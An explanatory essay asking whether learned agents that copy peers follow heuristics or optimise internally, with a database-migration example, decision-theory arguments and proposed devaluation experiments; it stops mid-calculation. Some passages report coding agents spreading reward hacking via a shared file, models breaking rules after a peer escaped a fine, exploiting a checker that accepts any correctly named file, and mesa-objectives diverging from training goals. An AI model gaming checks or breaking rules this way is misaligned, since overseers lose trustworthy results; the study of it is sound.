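# Copying the majority, copying the successful and avoiding failures: heuristics or hidden optimisation in learned agents

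## Three ways of copying and two explanations of them

Social learning is learning from what others do and what happens to them, rather than from one's own trial and error. Biologists, psychologists and economists have studied it for decades in fish, birds and people. It now concerns artificial agents too, because many work in groups and can read each other's output. Some researchers describe social learning as a set of simple rules, such as doing what most others do. Others describe it as inference, in which a rational agent treats what others do as evidence about what works. The same act of copying usually fits both descriptions, and it is hard to tell which is correct for a trained neural network, whose decision rule no programmer wrote.

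Suppose a software agent has to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. It can use method X or method Y, and the task description doesn't indicate which is better. The agent can open a shared file in which five teammates with similar jobs have listed their methods. Four used X and one used Y. In one version of the case, the file contains only this list, while in another it also records whether a checking program accepted or rejected each teammate's work.

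Real agents already face this situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) placed coding agents in teams with a file that every agent could open before submitting. The file listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not.

### Policy, expected utility, heuristic

An agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. For a small problem, the policy can be written as a table. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) does this for an agent that receives one of four noisy signals about whether the world is in state A or B, and must then pick the matching action. The table has a row for each signal and a column for each action, and each entry is the probability of taking that action after that signal. If a second agent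 also sees what the first one chose, its table needs eight rows, one for each combination of signal and observed choice. A language model observes long stretches of text, and there are far too many possible texts to list in a table, so its policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The same definition of a policy applies, but it does not specify how the network gets from observation to action, which is the point in dispute.

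Utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. To get the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If method X works with probability 0.8, success has utility 10 and failure has utility −5, then the expected utility of X is 8 − 1 = 7. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem about this. If an agent's preferences satisfy three conditions (ordering, continuity and independence), then there is a utility function on which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An agent can satisfy the theorem without calculating expected utilities, which is one reason to use the word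 "optimise" carefully.

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information and does not compare expected outcomes. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, "that ignore part of the information". The condition about expected outcomes matches *Why Heuristics Work* (Gigerenzer), which describes the user of a heuristic as looking for a good-enough solution rather than the best one.

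### The three rules

Copying the majority means choosing what most observed peers chose. The agent only needs to count: if four teammates chose X and one did not, it chooses X. The count doesn't include the teammates' results, their reasons, whether they decided independently, or whether they wanted the same thing. *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* (McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo, 2012) models the rule with a learner who samples three individuals at random and tends to adopt the majority behaviour among them.

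Copying the successful means choosing what peers with good observed results chose. An agent cannot use this rule with the version of the file that has no results. The agent ignores how many peers made each choice and does not check whether the method or something else, such as an easier batch of records, produced the success. If the checking program gave scores and the only user of Y got the highest, an agent that copies the top scorer would pick Y, while an agent that copies the majority would still pick X.

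Avoiding observed failures means dropping any option that the agent saw end badly, for itself or for a peer. The agent ignores good results, even those from the option it drops. This rule is also incomplete in a way that the other two are not, because it only eliminates options. If the file shows one rejection, for Y, dropping Y leaves only X. With ten methods, dropping one would leave nine, and the agent would need another rule to choose among them. If the file shows rejections for both X and Y, the agent has no option left.

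Researchers in several fields catalogued these rules. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", proposed in 1955 to replace the perfectly informed calculator of economic theory with an agent whose information and computing power are limited. His own rule, satisficing, has the agent go through its options until one reaches a preset level, and it involves no peers. The copying rules come from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on cultural transmission, and their 1985 book is the earliest analysis that McElreath and colleagues cite for majority copying and for copying by payoff. In 2004 the biologist Kevin Laland gathered the rules under the name "social learning strategies" and divided them into rules about when to copy and rules about whom to copy. Barfuss and colleagues put the number of documented strategies at 25 or more. Gigerenzer and his co-workers added social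 rules to their "adaptive toolbox", a list of heuristics that people probably use. The last two of the ten that Gigerenzer lists are imitating the majority and imitating the successful. Avoiding observed failures has no separate entry there or in McElreath and colleagues' table, so the theory behind it is less developed.

### Habit or optimisation

According to the habit explanation, the agent is disposed to do X when it encounters a cue such as "most did X" or "X was marked a success". Copying may well have worked in the past, and that may be why the agent has this disposition, but it doesn't compare outcomes when it chooses.

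Deciding this way can work well. Gigerenzer describes a test that compared twelve optimising investment policies with dividing money equally among the available funds. Across seven allocation problems, none of the twelve beat the equal split. They had fitted the noise in ten years of past data, and with fifty assets they would have needed about 500 years of data to do better than the equal split. An agent with five entries in a shared file also has very little data, so its estimates of success rates will be rough.

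There is some direct evidence that people copy in this way. In one condition of the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants saw both the private signals others had received and the actions others took. The signals contained all the relevant information, so an ideal reasoner would have ignored the actions, but participants responded to both. A three-parameter model in which people respond noisily to the two cues fitted the data well in every condition.

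On the optimisation explanation, the agent treats its peers' choices and results as evidence about outcomes. If four teammates chose X, they probably had a reason, and an accepted result is more direct evidence. The agent updates its probabilities and picks the method with the higher expected utility. It has no rule to copy, so it may do the opposite of its peers if the other method has the higher expected utility.

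In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind and tested it with a game in which players could watch others or explore for themselves. The model estimates how useful it would be to watch another player, given that player's likely goal and how informative their next moves will be, and weighs this against the value of exploring. It matched people's trade-offs quantitatively. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022) reports similar evidence from the group performance of 682 participants. People did better in larger groups, and only a model whose agents infer what others know could account for the size of the improvement. Simulated agents with simple copying heuristics scored below 0.2 in groups of up to six, whereas agents that made inferences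 passed that score in groups of three. The comparison covers only the heuristics tested, and a better one might have closed the gap.

Copying that varies with circumstances is evidence against a fixed habit, but it does not by itself show optimisation. Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018) find in their review, *Social Learning Strategies*, that humans and other animals vary their copying with experience, state and context, and that one individual may use several strategies. They also think these strategies probably involve associative learning, in which an animal comes to link a cue with a reward. A large enough set of such links, each tied to its own context, can look very flexible to an observer.

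### Why ordinary copying does not decide the matter

This example uses the version of the file without results and assumes that exactly one of the two methods works. Success has utility 1 and failure 0. Before opening the file, the maximiser considers X and Y equally likely to work. It also assumes that each teammate, deciding independently, had a 70% chance of picking the right method. Each choice of X then multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.7/0.3, and each choice of Y divides them by the same amount. If four teammates chose X and one chose Y, the odds in favour of X are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. The expected utility is therefore 0.93 for X and 0.07 for Y, so the maximiser picks X, as does the agent that merely counts. On these assumptions, the two agents will agree for every possible split of the five teammates, because the odds always favour the method with more users.

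Results do not help tell the two explanations apart if they favour the more common method. For example, the program might accept all four jobs done with X and reject the one done with Y. Without the assumption that only one method works, an agent that began by treating every success rate as equally likely should now estimate the rate at 5/6 for X and 1/3 for Y (successes plus one, divided by trials plus two). The maximiser picks X, and so do all three copying rules.

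*Management Fads, Pedagogies and Soft Technologies* makes the same criticism of economic models of herding, in which people follow a fashion because they update their beliefs by the rules of probability. These models prove that conformity could be rational, but not that people reason this way, since much simpler rules also lead to conformity.

Data on language models can fit both explanations. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports how often various models complied with a rule, depending on the size of the fine and on what had happened to a peer, with 25 runs per condition. When the fine was small, DeepSeek V3.2 complied in 20% of control runs, in 79% after a peer was fined and in 4% after a peer escaped punishment. When the fine was large, the figures were 96%, 100% and 92%. A maximiser might well behave like this, because a peer's escape lowers the apparent risk of punishment, but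 a heavy enough fine deters even at low risk. However, a model with a habit of breaking the rule when a peer got away with it, and a stronger habit of complying when the fine is large, would produce much the same numbers.

### Where a trained agent's policy comes from

Developers start with a network whose weights are random and adjust the weights in stages, without writing either a habit or a calculation into the agent. In pretraining, the network receives vast amounts of human text, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The network thus learns to imitate people, who often follow crowds and recommend what worked for others. Vaid cites evidence that language models reproduce human conformity along with other patterns of human judgement. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the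 model attempts a task, a grader (a person, another model or a test program) scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. An agent that plays games or controls a robot may skip the text and learn from reward alone. It can do this without understanding its observations. The simulated agents of Barfuss and colleagues cannot interpret their signals and learn only which reward tends to follow which action after which signal. In both stages the algorithm responds to the network's output, so if copying raised the score, training strengthens whatever in the network led to the copying, whether a habit, a comparison of outcomes or some mixture.

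### When the cue and the outcome come apart

The difference starts to matter when the cue stops tracking the outcome the agent cares about. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the example of a crowd heading for a famous Italian restaurant when you are craving Asian food. Someone who follows crowds out of habit goes to the Italian restaurant too, while someone who considers what the crowd wants and compares it with what they want themselves goes elsewhere.

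Something similar can happen with the shared file if the agent learns that three of the four users of X copied the first. A majority-copying habit still produces X, because the count is still four to one. For the maximiser, the file now contains only two independent choices, one for each method, so the odds return to even and any small reason to prefer Y, such as a line in the database manual, will lead it to choose Y. The agent might also learn that the checking program accepts every file with the right name, regardless of its contents. The label "accepted" then carries no information about whether the records arrived intact. A habit tied to the label will continue anyway, and correcting it requires removing the label or retraining the agent. If the agent is a maximiser that cares about the records, telling it about the fault should be enough.

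That last step depends on what the maximiser values. If training has left it with a preference for acceptance itself, it has no reason to give up X when it learns that the checker is faulty, and we could not distinguish it from an agent with a habit on this evidence alone. The maximiser might also find an easier way to get a file accepted that no teammate has tried, whereas an agent that only copies is limited to methods its teammates have already used.

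## What it means to say that a policy optimises

Saying that a trained agent optimises can mean three things. Training-level optimisation means that an algorithm adjusted the agent's weights until the agent scored better. As-if optimisation means that some utility function and set of beliefs would predict the agent's choices, whatever process produces them. Internal optimisation means that something inside the agent represents possible outcomes, evaluates them and selects an action by comparing them. The dispute about copying concerns internal optimisation, but people often support claims of internal optimisation with evidence for one of the other two.

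Each claim can be true when the other two are false. In the choice between methods X and Y, suppose a developer rewards a small network for successful migrations but stops the training early. The network now picks the right method more often, but it still favours whichever method is on the first line of the shared file, so shuffling the same five entries can change its choice. Training has optimised this network, but the network doesn't compare outcomes, and no fixed values for success and failure explain why its choice depends on the order of the lines.

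Suppose a programmer writes one line of code that counts the Xs and the Ys and returns the more common letter. Nobody trained this program, and it contains no outcomes or values, but it makes the same choices as the expected-utility maximiser in the earlier example.

Another hand-written program might estimate each method's chance of working, with a large random error each time, multiply that estimate by the value of success and return the method with the larger product. This program optimises internally, but it may choose X today and Y tomorrow from the same file, which no fixed utility function and beliefs would predict.

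A proof that a training method improves a policy, such as the theorem on models that imitate their own successes, therefore does not establish how the policy works internally.

### The argument from consistent choices

The usual case for as-if optimisation has two premises:

1. If an agent's choices are consistent, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximises.
2. The copying agent's choices are consistent.

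It follows that the copying agent maximises expected utility.

Support for the claim about utility functions comes from representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, such as an 80% chance of a successful migration and a 20% chance of a failed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the three conditions exactly:

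- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, then it ranks P at least as high as R.
- Continuity: if it ranks P, Q and R in that order, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to it as Q.
- Independence: if it ranks P at least as high as Q, it keeps that ranking when someone mixes both with the same prospect R in the same proportion.

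If all three hold, there is a function V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) such that the agent ranks P at least as high as Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q).

A shared file doesn't come with probabilities. Leonard Savage dealt with such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theorem the agent ranks acts, each with an outcome for every way the world might be (one outcome if X is the method that works, another if Y is). Savage derived both a utility function and a probability for each state of the world from a longer list of conditions on these rankings. An observer could work out the agent's beliefs and values from its choices.

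The premise that a copier's choices are consistent may fail, because those choices may violate continuity. An agent might care first about the chance that the checking program accepts its work, and use running time only to break ties. It would rank acceptance after one minute above acceptance after one hour, and both above rejection. Continuity requires that some gamble between acceptance after one minute and rejection be as good to the agent as certain acceptance after an hour. But every such gamble carries a risk of rejection, so the agent would prefer the certain acceptance to all of them. Take-the-best, a heuristic that decides on the most informative cue and ignores the rest unless there is a tie, has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such rules can be represented numerically, but only in a number system where one quantity can be infinitely larger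 than another.

Majority copying from a random sample of three, as McElreath and colleagues modelled it, raises a different difficulty. If three teammates used X and two used Y, seven of the ten possible samples have a majority for X and three have a majority for Y, so a learner that always follows its sample will choose X on some days and Y on others. A maximiser with a strict preference for X would never choose Y given the same record of five choices. A defender of the as-if view can reply that the learner saw only its sample, so its beliefs changed from day to day. This reply works, but it also shows how freely the observer can attribute beliefs to the learner.

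Even if both premises are true, it follows only that a utility function fits the choices. The economist Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, turned economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose. Simon thought this was a mistake, because a theory of decision-making should explain the procedures people use to choose.

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions rather than by how realistic its assumptions are. He described an expert billiard player who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, could measure the angles by eye and did the calculations instantly. Nobody believes that he does, but he would not be an expert if he couldn't get roughly the same results, so the formulas predict his shots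 well. By Friedman's standard, someone who uses expected utility to predict that an agent will pick X from a four-to-one file doesn't need to look inside the network.

It is reasonable to describe a skilled billiard player as if he calculates his shots, as long as the table stays level. If someone tilts it slightly, a player who does calculate can correct his next shot, while one who relies on a practised eye will keep missing for a while. Success on level tables doesn't show which kind of player he is. Developers who worry about a faulty checking program are worried about a similar change in conditions.

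Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer attacked the as-if approach in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), mainly targeting economists who claimed to have made it more realistic. When experiments showed that people depart from expected utility, behavioural economists mostly added terms to the utility function, for example for losses or unfair shares, and assumed that people maximise the longer function. Berg and Gigerenzer objected that this requires even more calculation from people, with no evidence that they perform it, and that extra terms make it easier to fit old data without necessarily predicting new data any better. A theorist could treat the copying agent in the same way. Suppose it stays with X after learning that three of the four users of X merely copied the first. The theorist can still describe it as a maximiser by adding a taste for agreeing with teammates to its utility function.

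### The triviality objection

If a theorist may add any term, there is no behaviour that fails to maximise something. Let π(s) be what a policy does in situation s, and define the utility of taking action a in that situation as

u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

A policy maximises expected utility if we assign an expected utility of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. This is true of a majority copier, an agent that always opposes the majority, and one that chooses according to the number of letters in its teammates' names.

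Any policy can be described as optimising a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which in this sense "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The cap's designer searched for a shape that would keep water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. We can write down such a utility function only if we already know the policy, so it doesn't help us predict what the policy will do.

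Three restrictions restore some content to the claim that a policy optimises. One is to define utility over outcomes only. Whether the records arrive intact, how long the job takes and what fee it incurs are outcomes, but choosing X and agreeing with the majority are not. This excludes the taste for agreement but very little else, because the observer can still adjust the beliefs attributed to the agent. For example, an agent that always opposes the majority is maximising its chance of success if it believes that each teammate is wrong 70% of the time. The observer therefore also has to establish what the agent believes, for instance by telling it the actual success rates.

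Another restriction is to keep the utility function fixed across situations. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent believes each teammate is right 70% of the time, and X now carries a fee. If teammates split four to one in favour of X, its chance of success is about 0.85 higher than Y's. If they split three to two, the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of 0.4. An agent that minds each unit of the fee equally should therefore tolerate a little over twice as high a fee in the four-to-one case before switching to Y, however much it minds paying. An agent that only counts teammates' choices would ignore the fee in both cases. Without this restriction, a theorist could choose a new utility function for each split and explain any pair of switching points.

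The utility function should also be simple. In the version of the file with results, each of the five entries can be X or Y, accepted or rejected, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible files. The trivial function has to list a choice for every one. A function that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, combined with a rule for updating beliefs, is a short description that generates all 1,024 choices. The rule "choose what most of them chose" also generates a choice for every file and is just as short. Simplicity therefore rules out the trivial utility function but doesn't favour the maximiser over the copier. Finding out which short description still fits in a new situation requires an experiment.

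### Describing reward as pattern completion

Conversely, one can describe a maximiser as something that only continues patterns. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose a theory of human behaviour without numerical rewards or utilities. They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which continues whatever sequence of symbols is in working memory. In this theory, people act as if asking themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Majority copying fits easily into this account. An agent reads the shared file, concludes that people on this team use X, and uses X.

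To show that the theory explains as much as reward-based theories, Leibo and colleagues imagine a text that gives the goal of a game as maximising a quantity r, describes the game's current state, and ends with the question of what the player will do next. A powerful enough network will continue the text with the action most likely to maximise r, perhaps after writing out some reasoning. Pattern completion would then also explain any behaviour that reward can explain.

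Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treat rational choice as a learned custom. Economists and managers learn to list their options, consider the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest expected value, and they keep doing so partly because their colleagues penalise people who don't.

The construction works, but it depends heavily on the network being "powerful enough". If the game is new, the network cannot recall which action yields the most r. It has to work this out, either in its internal computation or in the reasoning it writes, and the obvious way to do that is to compare outcomes. A network that writes out the options and their consequences and then acts on the comparison is optimising internally by any ordinary standard, even though each word also continues a pattern. If there are no limits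 on the network, the theory can account for any policy as trivially as the utility function of ones and zeros can, since every policy is a set of probabilities for the next action given what came before. The theory becomes more informative once it specifies what the network learned from.

Flexible behaviour is not enough to show that a policy optimises. In one example from Leibo and colleagues, a character called Alice likes apples and takes an apple from the table. If the network retrieves a memory that her friend asked her to save the apple for him, she probably takes the banana instead, although nothing in the model computes a utility. A language model that has read many discussions of copied opinions might similarly switch from X to Y on learning that three users of X copied the first user, simply because people in such texts discount copied votes.

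The claim to greater parsimony is weaker. One argument for it is that both theories need a large network to supply common sense, but only the reward-based theory also needs a reward function, which is notoriously hard to specify. This is reasonable for rich social situations but not for the shared file, where a maximiser needs two utilities and an estimate of the teammates' accuracy, whereas the pattern completer needs a whole language model. Leibo and colleagues also assume that the network's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences", and later say that it "induces a latent preference ordering". So the network still has preferences, but the modeller gets them from the training data instead of writing them down.

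The other argument concerns where preferences come from. Reward-based theories usually take tastes as given, but people often come to like what they grew up with. In the 2024 paper's example, someone with many happy memories of sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music concludes that they must be the kind of person who likes it. Reward theorists can explain this with a slow process that forms preferences and a fast one that acts on them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that such additions resemble Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that made his account of the planets fit observations. That criticism may be fair for people, but developers build both processes into a trained agent. Training slowly changes the weights, and the finished network then acts with the weights it has.

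Leibo and colleagues (2026) also cite a case of effective copying. Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) studied expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with these bows. The experts did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way". An observer could describe the design as the solution to an optimisation problem that no bow maker solved. Leibo and colleagues add that the experts' ignorance would be mysterious if they were rational agents with an accurate model of the world. That goes too far, because a maximiser who knew that the elders' bows worked and had no tested alternative would also copy the elders.

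### Heuristics as the best use of limited resources

Savage saw a problem with applying his theory to real people. To comply with it, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for such costs, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

Lieder (2020) defines resource rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. He takes the idea from work in artificial intelligence on programs with limited computing power. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) begin *Resource-rational analysis* by observing that "infinitely many mechanisms" can generate any given behaviour, and they narrow the possibilities by assuming that the mind has limited resources and uses them rationally.

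The shared file shows how this can justify copying. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the agent can learn for certain which method works by reading the database manual, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Always reading gives it 0.9. Always copying the majority of five independent teammates, each right 70% of the time, gives it 0.837 on average. The majority is right with probability 0.986 after a five-to-nothing split, 0.927 after four to one and 0.7 after three to two, so reading the manual is better only in the last case. An agent that copies a majority of at least four, and otherwise reads the manual, gets 0.925 on average. Someone has to do this calculation once, but the agent can then follow the rule without considering outcomes.

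Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, derived heuristics by computer in a similar way and compared them with what people do. Participants chose among six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. They could see the probabilities but had to click to reveal each payoff, which usually cost points. The researchers treated choosing the next click as a separate decision problem, in which the agent can either reveal another payoff or stop and take the gamble that looks best. A reinforcement-learning algorithm found a nearly optimal solution for each of fifty combinations of stakes, probabilities and click costs.

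The solutions included take-the-best and, when clicks were free, a strategy of inspecting almost everything. They also included a rule no one had described before, which is to inspect only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and stop at the first that is high enough.

The 2,368 participants used the same strategies as the model and mostly shifted between them in the directions it predicted, but they earned only 57.1% as many points. Choosing strategies poorly suited to the occasion accounted for 63% of the shortfall, and the largest part of this came from trials on which people gambled at random when they should have looked at something first. Krueger and colleagues therefore present their model as a standard for how people should decide and warn against treating it as a description of how people do decide.

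The model is stronger because it could fail in this way. If a theorist may choose the penalty for thinking after seeing the behaviour, almost any shortcut will count as optimal, and the triviality objection applies again. Krueger and colleagues set the price of a click themselves. When they added a hidden penalty to match how little information people gathered, it explained only 23% of the shortfall.

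The other version of the middle position starts from uncertainty about the world. A prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing the data, and a strong prior takes a lot of data to change. In *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, Parpart, Jones and Love built two models that learn by the rules of probability, and proved that the models turn into take-the-best and tallying as their priors become more extreme. Tallying means counting the cues for and against an option, weighting them equally.

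Majority copying is tallying with teammates as the cues. Suppose four teammates use X and are each right 60% of the time, while a fifth uses Y and is right 99% of the time. The odds are then almost 20 to 1 in favour of Y. A reasoner that starts certain that all five are equally reliable can never learn otherwise from their records, so it will keep weighting them equally and choose X. A reasoner with a weaker prior would give the fifth teammate more weight as the evidence came in.

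*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2017) reports simulations in which models between the two extremes did best. Giving some information less weight worked better than ignoring it completely. The paper concludes that heuristics work because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they are simple.

Someone who thinks that agents copy out of habit can accept much of this, because an agent with limited resources may do best by following a rule that compares no outcomes. However, they must give up the idea that ignoring information is good in itself. Those who favour optimisation can use this account to explain which rule suits which situation, but they must accept that the optimising may have happened long before the choice, during evolution or training. Krueger and colleagues note that finding the resource-rational strategy is itself an intractable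 problem, and that people are generally thought to acquire their heuristics slowly rather than work them out for each decision.

### When training produces an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on how its behaviour looks from outside, so it excludes bottle caps. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion by which it ranks its options is its mesa-objective. Training favours networks that score well on the developers' criterion, but the network's own criterion may differ, which is part of the argument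 that reward need not be a model's goal.

An agent that scores both X and Y by their expected results and takes the better one fits this definition, although its search covers only two options. A less clear case is a network that estimates only the probability that the majority's method will work, and follows the majority if that probability is above one half. Such a network represents an outcome but hardly compares alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists.

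They also ask when training would produce one. A policy in the form of a table never qualifies, because it stores a separate response to every input. A network that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly has no need to search, since a few simple rules are enough. Search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, and they illustrate this with a small model. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, N the number of situations that each need a completely different policy, and x the amount of optimisation that the network does for itself when it acts. Building in that ability uses up f(x) of the training, and the rest has to be divided among the N situations. Training should then choose the x that maximises

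(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each further unit of search is harder to build in than the one before, the best x is the point where the next unit would take exactly N units of training. With few situations, that point comes early and the model relies mostly on stored responses. With a great many, it is best to build in a lot of search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. In 2019 they also expected most networks to consist of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. That argument is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they act, because they do more of their work at run time.

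An agent that only chooses between two methods from a five-line file could rely on stored responses. Search is more plausible if the agent has to migrate many unfamiliar databases or work out why its teammates chose as they did. People often act as optimisers, so an agent that predicts them may have to represent how they compare outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could then use the same process to make its own decisions.

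## Experiments that can tell a copying habit from optimisation

Suppose an agent that opens a four-to-one file uses the majority's method in 80% of its runs. A habit could produce that figure, and so could a comparison of outcomes or a blend of the two. A formula in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) makes the ambiguity exact. It gives the best policy for an agent that gains from good outcomes but pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which for a language model could be the network as it was before reinforcement learning:

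π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking action a in situation s, and τ is the weight of the penalty. With only two methods, the formula becomes a sum:

log-odds of X over Y = log(π_ref(X)/π_ref(Y)) + (Q(X) − Q(Y))/τ

An agent that copies in 80% of runs chooses X over Y at odds of 4 to 1. These odds may come entirely from the reference policy, with X and Y equally valuable, or entirely from X being more valuable. Y could even be the more valuable method, if the reference policy's odds are 8 to 1 for X and the difference in value halves them.

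A more informative experiment changes only the outcomes. If the reference term stays fixed, any change in the odds comes from the value term. Keeping it fixed is harder than it looks with a language model, because the outcomes are described in the model's input text, and the reference policy may also respond to changes in that text.

### What each explanation predicts

In every row of this table, four teammates used X and one used Y. The habit is to copy the majority. The optimiser treats each teammate as having had an independent 70% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, unless the row changes this.

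| What changes | Example | Habit | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed payoffs of peers | The jobs done with X show low scores, and the job done with Y a high one | X | Y |
| Whether peers judged independently | Three users of X copied the first | X | Either; a small reason for Y is enough |
| Cost of each kind of error | Wrongly using X destroys records; wrongly using Y wastes an hour | X | Y, if the first error costs over 13 times as much |
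| The agent's own goal | X keeps old order histories and Y is quicker; this customer doesn't want the histories | X | Y |
| Beliefs about consequences | A notice warns that the new database now corrupts files made with X | X | Y |

The figure of 13 comes from the four-to-one split, which puts the odds at 12.7 to 1 in favour of X. At those odds, the two choices have equal expected losses when wrongly choosing X loses 12.7 times as much as wrongly choosing Y. After a three-to-two split, the switching point drops to 2.3. An agent that simply avoids anything described as dangerous might also abandon X, but it would have no reason to switch near 13 after the first split and near 2 after the second.

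A habit of copying the successful would also pass the payoff test, because it follows the displayed scores. To detect this habit, an experimenter has to keep the scores in favour of X while changing the agent's goal or its beliefs about consequences. One switch to Y is still weak evidence of optimisation, because the agent could have a separate habit for each row, such as distrusting copied votes. Explaining each further row the agent passes would require another habit, and explaining the switching points would require a habit with numerical thresholds.

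### Devaluation tests

Changing the agent's own goal is a standard test in animal learning. *Predictive representations* (2024) cites Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments among the key early studies. A rat learns an action that earns food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable (outcome devaluation), for example by feeding the rat until it is full. The rat can then act again, but no food arrives, so it cannot learn anything new from the result. If the rat acts to get food, it should stop, but if it acts out of habit, it should carry on, because nothing has weakened its link between the situation and the action.

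*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained animals often keep performing an action after its reward has been devalued. When researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, animals remained sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that the region supports habits.

However, an agent may also carry on because it hasn't learned what its choice leads to. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did, but they more often kept responding for outcomes they had been told were now worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so they may have had no reason to stop, with or without a habit.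 De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through very long training and failed each time. An experimenter should therefore check that the copying agent has learned what X delivers before concluding anything from its continued choice of X.

Stopping is also ambiguous, because an agent can respond to devaluation at once without planning ahead. It can store a prediction of which situations tend to follow each action, known as a successor representation, and multiply it by what those situations are worth now. As *Predictive representations* points out, the early experiments changed only the rewards, so this agent would have passed them as easily as one that plans with a model of the world. It fails when an action starts to lead somewhere new, because its stored prediction is out of date, which is why the last two rows of the table are separate. By the definition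 used here, the agent still optimises internally even when its predictions are old, since it values predicted outcomes and compares them.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for machines but have not run it. One copy of an agent gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenters then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero unannounced in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. If continued responding is due to habit, only the long-trained copy should keep responding. It should still encode which response earns which outcome, and silencing the pathway from cue to response should make it sensitive to the outcome's value again. If the agent instead encodes outcomes poorly, both copies should keep responding, and silencing the pathway should not help.

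A language model may also switch to Y only because people in its training text do so in similar cases. To test for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose asking models from other developers to predict the result in advance. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about traumatic events and less anxious after a relaxation text. Three models predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader, so the study could not distinguish a state of anxiety from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 published studies, and none of those that used a model trained on text had ruled out this explanation.

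Their standard is designed for claims that a machine shares a human process, so a copying experiment can use a somewhat looser one. A model that works out the better method in an unfamiliar case has compared outcomes, even if it learned to do so by reading. The model might instead recall the answer from text it has read, but unfamiliar numbers make this less likely. Many texts advise caution when errors have serious consequences, but few contain the specific answer to a new problem, such as 12.7.

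### Fourteen copies in twenty runs

A network picks its output partly at random, so results are rarely all or nothing. Suppose an experimenter swaps the payoffs so that copying is now the bad choice. A habit copies with probability 0.9 and an optimiser with probability 0.1, and the agent copies in 14 of 20 independent runs. Each copy is nine times as likely under the habit, and each refusal nine times as likely under the optimiser. The likelihood ratio is

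(0.9/0.1)¹⁴ × (0.1/0.9)⁶ = 9⁸ ≈ 43 million to 1

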